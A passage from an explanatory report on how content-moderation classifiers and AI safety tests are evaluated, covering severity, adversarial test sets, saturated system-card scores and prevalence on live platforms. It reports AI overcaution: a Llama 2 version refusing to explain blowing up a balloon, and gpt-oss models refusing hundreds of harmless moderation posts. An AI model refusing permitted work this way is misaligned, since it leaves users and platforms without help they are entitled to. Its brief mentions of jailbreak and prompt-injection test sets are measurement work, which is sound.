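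The scores change considerably with the severity level at which a response counts as harmful. The overall figures in the table imply that about 15% of the responses are at level 1. For a platform that allows level 1, BingoGuard's recall would be about 90% instead of 79%, and the 19.3% of level 1 responses it flags would count as false positives.

A guard model's confidence is a poor measure of severity. Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard both gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 at every severity level, though the averages apparently include only responses the models had flagged. The test set has several responses to each of 279 requests. BingoGuard's probabilities did not rank the responses in order of severity for 80 of these requests, and Llama Guard 3's did not for 56. BingoGuard can also predict the severity level directly, and its macro F1 on that task was 78.4, compared with 54.3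 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt.

Without severity labels, a tester can calculate recall only for all violating posts together. In the made-up example below, each classifier catches 900 of 1,000.

| Classifier | Mild posts caught | Severe posts caught | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 846 of 900 (94%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 90% |
| B | 801 of 900 (89%) | 99 of 100 (99%) | 90% |
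| C | 18 of 100 (18%) | 882 of 900 (98%) | 90% |

Classifiers A and B have identical overall recall on the same test set, but A misses 46 severe posts and B only one. The developers of C tested it mainly on severe posts, so its failure on mild ones barely lowers its overall recall. On the test set used for A and B, C's recall would be 26%.

### Harmless items that look like violations

Harmless borderline items need their own tests, because a model can do well on violations simply by being too cautious. *XSTest* (2023) measures how often chat models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, claiming that the question made no sense. The researchers concluded that several leading models of the time overreacted to certain words.

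Yin and colleagues later tested guard models on the same suite, and F1 ranged from 88.3 for Llama Guard 3 to 94.9 for BingoGuard. F1 also depends on how many unsafe requests a model misses, so these scores don't measure false alarms alone. BingoGuard's training data included harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one about a programmer killing a computer process. Shire and Kim found that such training may not help much with prompts in other styles.

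A more extreme form of caution is refusing to judge a post at all. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, asked models to name the violations in 1,400 posts. Two open models from OpenAI often refused, mostly by returning an empty answer. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, refused 816 posts, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, refused 1,286. Since 420 of the posts were harmless and the smaller model answered only 114 in total, it refused at least 306 harmless posts.

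On another 2,000 posts, the smaller model refused about 94% of the time under three sets of rules and 33% of the time under a fourth. The posts were the same, so the instructions must have influenced the refusals. Dong and colleagues attribute the empty answers to safety training, though some could have a technical cause. They left both models out of their main comparison. A platform using such a model would have to decide how to handle posts without a verdict, and a tester who scored only the answered posts would miss the problem.

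### Several violations at once, and rules that change

In one of the two tasks in the GMP benchmark, a model must pick every violation that applies to each of 1,400 posts from a list of 12, such as insults, graphic violence and attacks on a religion. Of the 980 violating posts, 81% have at least two labels. Many of these combinations are artificial because the researchers used the language model Grok-3 to merge short texts on related topics into one.

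A model must decide whether each of the 2,000 posts breaks the rules of a particular place, and anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. The same post can therefore be a violation in one place and allowed in another.

| Setting | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Comments on a news livestream | Hate based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination by social class; immoral behaviour |
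| Esports live chat | Hate based on sexual orientation or religion; insults based on gender; discrimination against disabled people |
| Shopping reviews | All insults; immoral behaviour; hate based on nationality or sexual orientation |
| Coding forum | All hate; prejudice based on gender or nationality; insults about appearance |

Three language models labelled the posts in GMP. The researchers classed a post as easy if all three models agreed, medium if two agreed, and hard if all three differed. A human expert decided the labels for hard posts. Unlike many test sets, GMP deliberately keeps disputed items, and hard posts make up 30% of each task.

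The next table gives results for five of the more than 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. Coverage is the average share of a violating post's labels that the model found. The last four columns show F1 under each set of rules.

| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Coverage | News | Esports | Shopping | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
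| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Micro F1 is much higher than macro F1 because the models did better on common violations, and macro F1 gives each category equal weight. The posts carry 575 labels for insults but only 34 for drug abuse and 38 for age discrimination. A platform that deletes a post for any violation can miss some labels as long as it finds one, but it needs all of them to explain the decision or to send the post to the right specialist.

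The labels are open to doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1 were two of the three models that produced them, which gives both an advantage on the easy and medium posts. In one published example, an antisemitic joke with an explicit sexual reference has the labels "religion" and "gender". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "religion" and "sexual content", which fits the benchmark's definitions at least as well as the official labels do.

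Dong and colleagues attribute the low scores under some rules to safety training, which makes models condemn offensive language even where the rules allow it. The gap between esports chat and shopping reviews is weak evidence for this, because F1 rises with the share of posts that are violations. By their labels, fewer than a quarter of the posts can break the esports rules, while at least 591 of the 2,000 break the shopping rules, and probably far more. A classifier with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.67 if a fifth of the posts were violations and 0.86 if half were, a difference about as large as the one in the table.

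DeepSeek-v3.1's precision supports their explanation better. It averaged 0.44 across the four sets of rules, so typically more than half of the posts the model flagged were allowed. The model's average F1 of 0.60 implies that it caught most of the real violations. In the other task, it wrongly flagged only 3% of the posts with no violation of any kind. Its false alarms under changing rules were therefore probably mostly posts that were offensive but permitted.

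Including two examples in the prompt raised the average F1 under changing rules from 0.58 to 0.61 for the six models tested this way. When DeepSeek-v3.1 reasoned at length before answering, it improved from 0.60 to 0.65 on the changing rules, but its macro F1 for naming violations fell from 0.57 to 0.47. GLM-4.5, also reasoning at length, got worse at both.

A more direct test of whether a model follows changed rules would use only posts whose correct verdict differs between two settings. As with contrast sets, a model would pass only if it got both verdicts right. For example, an insult that doesn't target anyone's gender is allowed in the esports chat but forbidden in a shopping review, so a model that always flags it would fail, regardless of the share of violations in the full set.

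## Items chosen because models fail on them

Another way to build a difficult test is to run a model on many items and keep those it gets wrong. Researchers began doing this on a large scale around 2020, because existing test sets were becoming too easy for new language models. AI companies now do something similar with conversations from their own products. Such sets are an efficient way to find weaknesses, but a model's score on them depends heavily on which model's failures were used to build them.

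### Writing items against a live model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) asked models to decide whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A crowd worker received a text and one of these three answers, and wrote a statement for which that answer would be correct. A model judged the statement immediately. If the model gave the assigned answer, the worker tried again. Otherwise, other people checked whether the assigned answer was correct. The researchers then trained a new model on the verified items and older data, and started another round against it.

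*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to hate speech. Trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless posts to try to fool a classifier, which the researchers retrained after each round. The final dataset of about 41,000 posts includes those the classifier got right. The table shows how often each round's model was wrong.

| Round | Adversarial NLI, verified errors as a share of attempts | Hate speech, errors as a share of posts |
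|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 27.8% |
| 4 | – | 27.7% |

The models became harder to fool, but Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round and used a wider range of texts in the third. These rates also depend on how skilled and persistent the writers were, so they don't measure how often a model would fail on text that wasn't written to fool it.

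In *Adversarial NLI*, BERT was right on about 87% of the items in an ordinary held-out test. It scored 0% on the first round's test set because the researchers had put only BERT's verified failures into it. A RoBERTa model trained on data from all three rounds scored 73.8% on the first round's test set, 48.9% on the second's and 44.4% on the third's, where guessing would give about 33%.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public website, *Dynabench*, where visitors could write items meant to fool a live model on four tasks, including hate speech detection. Kiela and colleagues argued that a fixed test set goes out of date as models improve, whereas people can keep adding new items to a dynamic one.

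### The saturation of safety tests

AI companies have run into the same problem with their safety tests. When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. For years, these cards gave scores on a standard set of requests for forbidden content, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. The score is the share of the model's responses that do not violate OpenAI's policies, as judged by an automatic grader. The model has to respond safely to these requests, whereas in the classification tests in earlier sections it had to label posts.

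OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) described the standard set as "relatively saturated", meaning that recent models scored too close to perfect for the set to show small improvements. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser, scored 1.000 in six of the eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, based on longer conversations that resemble those in its products. On this set, ChatGPT agent scored between 0.803 and 0.989, and the older model o3 scored between 0.672 and 0.925.

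A month later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave both kinds of score for four models. The table shows the categories that match most closely, with the standard score first and the Production Benchmarks score second.

| Category | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.983 → 0.573 | 0.991 → 0.658 | 0.983 → 0.656 | 1.000 → 0.692 |
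| Violent crime | 1.000 → 0.633 | 1.000 → 0.845 | 1.000 → 0.744 | 1.000 → 0.817 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 → 0.939 | 0.990 → 0.862 | 0.971 → 0.866 | 1.000 → 0.967 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 1.000 → 0.849 | 1.000 → 0.862 | 0.984 → 0.893 | 0.995 → 0.950 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 1.000 → 0.735 | 1.000 → 0.901 | 0.984 → 0.899 | 0.995 → 0.910 |

The standard set combines the last two categories into one, so its scores appear twice. On requests about violent crime, all four models scored perfectly on the standard set, but their scores on the harder set differed by up to 21 points. The models' ranking can also change between sets. GPT-4o scored higher than gpt-oss-20b on the standard self-harm requests but lower on both kinds of harder ones.

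The conversations in the harder set also have many turns, so a model may do worse on them because it loses track of a long exchange, rather than because any single request is difficult to judge.

Comparing models on a saturated test also takes more items. Suppose one model responds safely to 99.5% of standard requests and another to 99.75%, so the second fails half as often. On 1,000 requests, we would expect about five failures from the first and two or three from the second, a difference smaller than its standard error. If the same models fail on 40% and 20% of a harder set, 100 items from that set are enough to tell them apart.

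Items that look adversarial are not always harder. In the same two cards, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 0.979 on requests about non-violent crime combined with known jailbreaks, compared with 0.692 on the Production Benchmarks. ChatGPT agent scored 0.987 and 0.826, respectively. The jailbreaks barely lowered the scores, possibly because developers had already trained their models to resist well-known ones. OpenAI later replaced this test with attacks that span several turns.

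Anthropic has also added a harder tier. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports higher-difficulty evaluations alongside the standard ones.

### What a score on a hard set refers to

In 2025, OpenAI described the new set as representative of production data, though it also said it had deliberately made the set more challenging. A reader could have concluded that ChatGPT agent gives a forbidden answer in a fifth of ordinary conversations involving harassment. OpenAI's 2026 cards are clearer. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) explains that OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

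In the same card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the difficult harassment conversations, so it failed on 17.8%. OpenAI also had the model write new final replies in a broad sample of real conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of its turns would violate the harassment policy. The failure rate on the difficult conversations is about 300 times as high. If every violation came from conversations as difficult as these, such conversations would make up about 0.3% of turns.

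The two kinds of test may also give different results on whether a new model is better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.948 on difficult conversations about sexual content, about the same as GPT-5.5's 0.944. In the simulation with ordinary conversations, the forecast rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This increase could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance test on several categories without correcting for how many it tested. But a platform that looked only at the difficult conversations would have had no reason to investigate it.

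The hard sets also seem to be small. Every extremism score in OpenAI's cards of April, May, July and August 2026 is a multiple of 1/53, rounded to three decimals, which suggests a set of 53 conversations. Each conversation would then count for 1.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's score of 1.000 and GPT-5.5's of 0.925 differ by four conversations, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two models were equally good. Even for conversations of exactly this kind, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's failure rate runs from about 3% to 18%.

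Test makers who collect a model's failures also collect items on which the model was right and the label was wrong. These items become a larger share of the set as real failures become rarer. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI found that the score was due to requests to translate text with forbidden content, and its policies allow such translations. Because of this problem, Nie and colleagues had people verify each apparent error.

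Changing a test can affect scores more than changing the model. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported scores on hate of 0.827 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.904 for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of GPT-5.6, listed both at 1.000. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. It doesn't say which change removed the errors. If most of the earlier errors were misjudged translation requests, the earlier scores understated how safe the models were.

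In that August table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765 on gore, between 0.906 and 0.982 in six other categories, and 0.997 on non-violent crime. In August 2025, no model in the table above scored higher than 0.692 on non-violent crime. The models have probably improved, but OpenAI may also have changed the conversations or the grading. Either way, part of the set that was meant to replace a saturated test is now nearly saturated too.

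### The selection effect

Scores on a hard set can be unfair even if every label is correct. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary items, with 400 failures in common.

| | A wrong | A right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wrong | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| B right | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A team that keeps the items A got wrong has a test set of 1,000 items. A scores 0% on it and B scores 60%, though both are right on 90% of ordinary items. If the team had collected B's failures instead, the two scores would be reversed. In general, B's error rate on A's failures is

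$$\Pr(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{both wrong})}{\Pr(A \text{ wrong})}$$

When a test consists only of items that model A fails on, model B's score depends on how much the two models' errors overlap, ranging from 100% if they share no errors to 0% if B fails on all the same items. B can therefore outscore A even if it is the worse model overall. Suppose A fails on 1,000 ordinary items and B fails on 1,500, including 500 of the items A fails on. On a test made up of A's failures, B scores 50% and A scores 0%.

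Chance has a similar effect when a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose A always fails on 100 of the 10,000 items, fails half the time on another 1,800, and never fails on the rest. A single run produces about 1,000 failures, 100 from the first group and 900 from the second. If the team runs A again on these 1,000 items, A fails on only about 550. Its score on them rises from 0% to about 45%, although the model hasn't changed. If the team had released an update between the two runs, it might have credited the update with the improvement.

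Collecting failures from several models makes comparisons fairer only among those models. In the table, A or B got 1,600 items wrong, and both models score 37.5% on that set. A new model, C, that also fails on 1,000 ordinary items, 600 of them in this set, would score 62.5% and look much better than A and B. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks could favour new models in this way, because OpenAI built the benchmarks around the failures of existing models.

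OpenAI acknowledges this selection effect in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts that other AI models wrote. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI calls expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate Astra's training data. This makes it less likely that Astra only learned to recognise a familiar attacker's style, but the selection effect remains because this attacker's prompts were also aimed at the older models.

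A second test avoids most of the problem. Its attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns, so every model faces attacks tailored to it. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, which is stronger evidence of improvement than its results on the fixed prompts.

Another check is to compare a hard set with one that nobody selected for failures. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, and on prompts typical of conversations that rely heavily on facts. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had an error rate about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on both sets. If the improvement came mainly from selection, it should have been larger on the flagged conversations, so selection probably explains little of it.

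Training on collected failures creates the opposite bias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported two tests of prompt injection and noted that both were held-out parts of data OpenAI had used in training. On one of them, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.998 for GPT-5.4. The attacks are adversarial, but they resemble ones used in training, so the scores are in-distribution and don't measure how well a model resists unfamiliar attacks. By September, OpenAI had retired both tests as saturated.

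### The dispute over adversarial test sets

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) agrees that the usual test sets had become too easy, but argues that selecting items on which current models fail obscures the abilities that a test should measure. Such a set may contain many rare words or doubtful labels just because the model used to select the items failed on them, and it leaves out every skill that model had already mastered. If a later model loses one of those skills, its score on the set won't fall.

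Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested part of this objection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy items out of existing test sets. Stronger filtering models left harder sets, but the ranking of the models they then tested could change considerably with the choice of filtering model. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most contested labels. On a smaller scale, they found similar effects in sets that people had written against a model, including *Adversarial NLI*, where the model used in collection was put at the greatest disadvantage.

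Supporters can reply that these sets are meant to find faults, not to estimate how common they are. A developer who learns that a model gives dangerous advice late in a long conversation can start fixing the problem, however rare it is. A random sample might need millions of conversations to include one example. The objection about contested labels is also weaker here, because someone can read each failure and discard those that are not real errors, as OpenAI did with the translation requests.

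This reply is convincing but incomplete, because developers also use the sets to compare models. OpenAI describes its difficult factuality prompts as "a sensitive research signal over time", and its cards list successive models side by side. The selection effect can distort this measure of progress. The problem is less serious when the failures came from none of the compared models, or equally from all of them.

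A decline on a hard set is often more informative than an improvement, because the selection effect usually favours the newer model. In OpenAI's August card, the share of safe replies in conversations where a simulated user talks about self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during its online experiments and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. The simulated conversations may be unrealistic, or the failures may be too rare to show up in an online experiment. A developer can help distinguish these explanations by reading the failed conversations and looking for similar ones in real traffic.

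## Samples from live platforms

A hard test set can show what a classifier gets wrong, but platform operators also need to know how often it errs on ordinary posts. They can measure this directly by having people label a random sample of posts from a live platform. Violations are so rare in such samples that even a good classifier may flag more acceptable posts than violating ones.

### Rare violations and precision

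Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on two sets of 10,000 posts.

| | Half the posts violate | 1% of posts violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

The classifier's error rate for violating posts is the same in both sets, as is its error rate for harmless posts. Its precision falls sharply in the second set because there are 50 times fewer violations and almost twice as many harmless posts to wrongly flag. Overall accuracy rises slightly because most posts in that set are harmless, and the classifier is slightly better at those.

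For any prevalence π, the odds that a flag is correct are

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The second fraction on the right is 0.90/0.05, or 18. At 1% prevalence, the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 99, which gives the 15% in the table. For half of its flags to be right at that prevalence, the classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.9% without losing recall.

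### One day on Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how rare hate speech is on Twitter and how well public classifiers find it. They started from nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, about 375 million. From these they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in total.

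Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following detailed guidelines. A hateful tweet attacks people for a characteristic such as gender, religion or, in this study, political affiliation. An offensive tweet contains insults or profanity but no such attack. On average, only 0.7% of tweets were hateful, and the share was below 2% everywhere.

The researchers tested the public hate speech classifiers that were most popular in August 2024 for each language or country, along with Perspective and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The mean was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the live tweets.

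The HateCheck score would have been a very poor forecast of performance on the live tweets. But the three figures are not directly comparable, because average precision depends on prevalence. If a program ranks posts at random, the share of hateful posts among the first 100 is about the same as in the whole set, so its average precision is roughly the prevalence, which is 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on the live tweets.

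One of the tested classifiers scored 65.9% on HateCheck, slightly less than a random ranking would, and 0.6% on the live English tweets, of which 0.4% are hateful. It was close to useless on both sets, yet its HateCheck score is about 100 times its score on the tweets, because a much larger share of HateCheck is hateful. It scored 21.7% on the academic datasets, so perhaps a fifth of those English posts are hateful.

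The odds formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop the class mix could explain. Lowering the prevalence from 69% to 0.7% divides the odds that a flag is correct by about 316. A classifier with 95% precision on HateCheck would have about 6% precision on the live tweets, even if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. The fall from 87.2% to 9.4% therefore does not prove that the classifiers recognise hate less well in real tweets.

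Dividing each score by the prevalence does not make the scores comparable either, because a perfect classifier would reach only 1.45 times chance on HateCheck but 143 times chance on the live tweets. The classifiers reached about 1.3 times chance on HateCheck and 13 times chance on the live tweets.

The 9.4% is also an average over good and bad models. The mean rises to about 20% with only the best model for each language and country. The two language models were at a particular disadvantage because they could give only four possible scores. The researchers asked each one three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of yes answers as its score. The models therefore could not rank the most blatant tweets above the merely likely ones, and their low results are weak evidence of how current language models would do.

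### What the classifiers got wrong

The classifiers also tended to mistake ordinary insults for hate, which the class mix does not explain. If their mistakes had been random, most of the wrongly flagged tweets would have been neutral, because most tweets are. But when Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country had rated most hateful, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, US and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among these 50.

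Mistaking offensive tweets for hateful ones does more damage on a live platform than in many test sets. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, so a classifier that flags even a small share of them will fill its queue with tweets that are offensive but not hateful.

Some of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted hate speech to discuss it. HateCheck had found that older classifiers also misjudged such quotations. Other high-scoring neutral tweets were replies that might be hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

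Among the hateful tweets that the best classifiers failed to place in their top 1%, attacks on political groups were overrepresented in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Tweets on which the three annotators had disagreed were also overrepresented, so some of the misses are borderline items.

Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample, but academic datasets contain relatively little of it. None of the seven groups in the English HateCheck is political. The researchers measured how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those in each sample, and a closer match was strongly correlated with higher average precision (*r* = 0.76). The amount of labelled data was not a significant predictor. This is plausible evidence that developers have trained on the wrong kinds of hate, but it comes from only 12 samples, some of which share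 a language, and the correlation does not adjust for prevalence.

Some of the misses may also come from different definitions, if a classifier's training labels didn't count attacks on political parties as hate.

### Differences between languages and countries

The best models had a mean average precision of 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The table gives the results, with 95% margins, for the samples whose prevalence the paper states.

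| Sample | Hateful tweets | Best average precision | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% (±5.8) | Perspective |
| German | 1.0% | 19.3% (±5.0) | Public classifier |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% (±3.4) | Perspective |
| English | 0.4% | 10.1% (±3.5) | Perspective |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% (±5.9) | Perspective |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% (±1.3) | Classifier trained on Nigerian tweets |
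| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% (±6.1) | Perspective |

Perspective did much better on Indian tweets than on American ones, even though researchers have produced far more data on American English. The paper attributes this mainly to the match between academic datasets and real targets, but differences in how common hateful tweets are probably explain much of it. In both countries, Perspective's average precision is about 25 times the share of hateful tweets.

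Nigeria is a clearer case because we can compare two models on the same tweets. The classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. Part of that lead may come from shared definitions, since the guidelines for labelling the live tweets drew on those used for the Nigerian classifier's training data. The margin of ±1.3 also looks too narrow for a sample with only about 60 hateful tweets. Still, the 22-point gap is good evidence that local training data help.

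The other samples are also small. Kenya's contains 31 hateful tweets, so its true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. For India, the paper gives 430 hateful tweets in one place, but a prevalence of 1.7% would mean about 340.

Because violations are so rare, small labelling errors matter too. A typical sample has about 140 hateful tweets and 19,860 others. If the annotators had wrongly labelled 0.1% of the others hateful, about 20 of the 160 tweets labelled hateful would be mistakes. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are obviously harmless, so this figure doesn't show how well they agreed on hate.

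### How many posts people would have to review

A platform can have people check what a classifier flags before it removes anything. The share *S* of all posts that they would have to read is

$$S = \frac{\text{recall}\times\pi}{\text{precision}}$$

For the classifier in the opening example, with 1% of posts in violation, this is 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.154, or 5.8%, which corresponds to the 585 flagged posts out of 10,000.

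With the best public models, reviewing the top-ranked 1% of tweets would have caught only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% would have caught 70% to 90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish. For English alone, 10% amounts to 5.1 million tweets a day. If 0.7% of tweets were hateful and reviewers caught 80% of those by reading the top 10%, about 6 of every 100 tweets they read would be hateful.

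These figures allow a fairer judgment than average precision does. When a classifier flags 10% of tweets and hardly any tweets are hateful, its false-positive rate must be a little under 10%. So the best models typically had a recall of 70% to 90% at that false-positive rate. BERT A, the older of the HateCheck classifiers, had a recall of 64% and a false-positive rate of 6.8% on held-out tweets from its own source. The models and labels differ, but by these measures the live results look much better than an average precision of 9.4% suggests, though still far from good enough for automatic removal. Recall remains low for Turkish, and low prevalence can't explain that.

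Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms' own systems may do better because platforms have private models and more information, such as a user's history and reports from other users. The study covers only text from one day on one platform. It may miss hate that Twitter removed within minutes, though the collectors retrieved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted.

### Bluesky posts and current models

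*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, by the researchers who ran the policy experiment described under rewording, tested current models on live posts. It introduced ModerationBench in September 2026, which consists of four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, with their text and images. The first is a random sample from March to December 2025. The second contains posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, in equal numbers for nine categories such as pornography, threats and rudeness. For the third, the researchers searched 40 million posts for ones that resembled the moderated posts but had no label. The fourth comes from verified organisations such as news media and universities, and none of its posts broke the rules.

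Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers then gave the models Bluesky's full policy and detailed rules for each label. Gemini 3.5 Flash performed best. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, show the F1 of a program that flags everything and Gemini's approximate false-positive rate.

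| Set | Violating posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if all flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 68% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 11.5% |
| Random | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

Gemini has its highest F1 on the moderated posts, but that score is barely higher than that of a program that flags everything, and Gemini wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts. These harmless posts are unusually difficult because Bluesky's service had judged all of them to be violations and the annotators then disagreed with it. Some of Gemini's errors here may be reasonable readings of the policy.

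Gemini has its lowest F1 and its lowest false-positive rate on random posts. Most of these posts are nothing like a violation, so they are easy to classify as acceptable. A forecast that used Gemini's recall and false-positive rate from the near-moderated set, adjusting only for prevalence, would have put its F1 on random posts at 0.29, which is too low.

Recall, which does not depend on prevalence, fell from 97% on moderated posts to 67% on random ones. Bluesky's service had already found the violations in the moderated set, so they were probably more obvious than the average violation. A test set made of past removals will therefore tend to overstate recall.

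Gemini's 67% recall is based on very few violating posts. A prevalence of 2.7% implies 27 violating posts among the 1,000, but every recall the paper reports for this set is a multiple of 1/24, and the reported flagging rates fit a total of 988 posts. The models therefore seem to have been scored on 24 violating and 964 harmless posts. Gemini caught 16 of the 24, which gives a 95% interval for its recall of about 45% to 84%. The next table lists the counts implied by the published rates.

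| System | Violations caught, of 24 | False alarms, of 964 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's moderation service | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |

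The first three models are too close to rank with confidence. The labels add to the uncertainty, since the two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than the number of violations they eventually agreed on. If they had resolved a few of those disagreements differently, every score in the table would have changed noticeably.

Even so, the general models clearly found more violations than Bluesky's own service, which caught 3 of the 24. This result may somewhat understate how well the service works. It labelled 0.3% of these posts but about 1% of all posts that the researchers collected in 2025, although the larger figure may include spam labels, which the benchmark leaves out. The service also uses fixed thresholds for image scores but relies on people to judge threats, intolerance and rudeness, and human moderators cannot read every post as the models did. The researchers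 chose the near-moderated posts for having no label, so the service's score of zero on that set is not evidence against it.

The guard models did worse than the general ones, so a model labelled as a moderation tool is not necessarily the better choice. Developers had trained the guard models to judge prompts and AI responses rather than social media posts. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations under its own policy and 4% under Bluesky's. Shieldstral, which is built to accept new policies, caught almost everything but wrongly flagged about a third of harmless random posts. Its size may be part of the problem, since it has 3 billion parameters and the Mistral model that the researchers compared it with has 24 billion.

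The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At Gemini's rates, checking them all would produce roughly 60,000 correct flags and 49,000 false alarms a day. At about one cent per post, it would also cost nearly $40,000 a day. A platform could reasonably use the model to choose posts for human review, but automatically deleting every flagged post would remove many harmless ones.

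Later studies that use the benchmark may not report results on the random posts separately. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) pooled the four sets, so that 30% of posts were violations, and reported an F1 of up to 79.6%. The reported accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 82% and a false-positive rate of about 10%. If 2.7% of posts were violations, those rates would give an F1 of 30%. The true F1 on random posts is probably higher, since many of the false positives must come from the difficult harmless posts in the moderated and near-moderated sets, but the pooled results cannot show how much higher.

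### What platforms disclose under EU law

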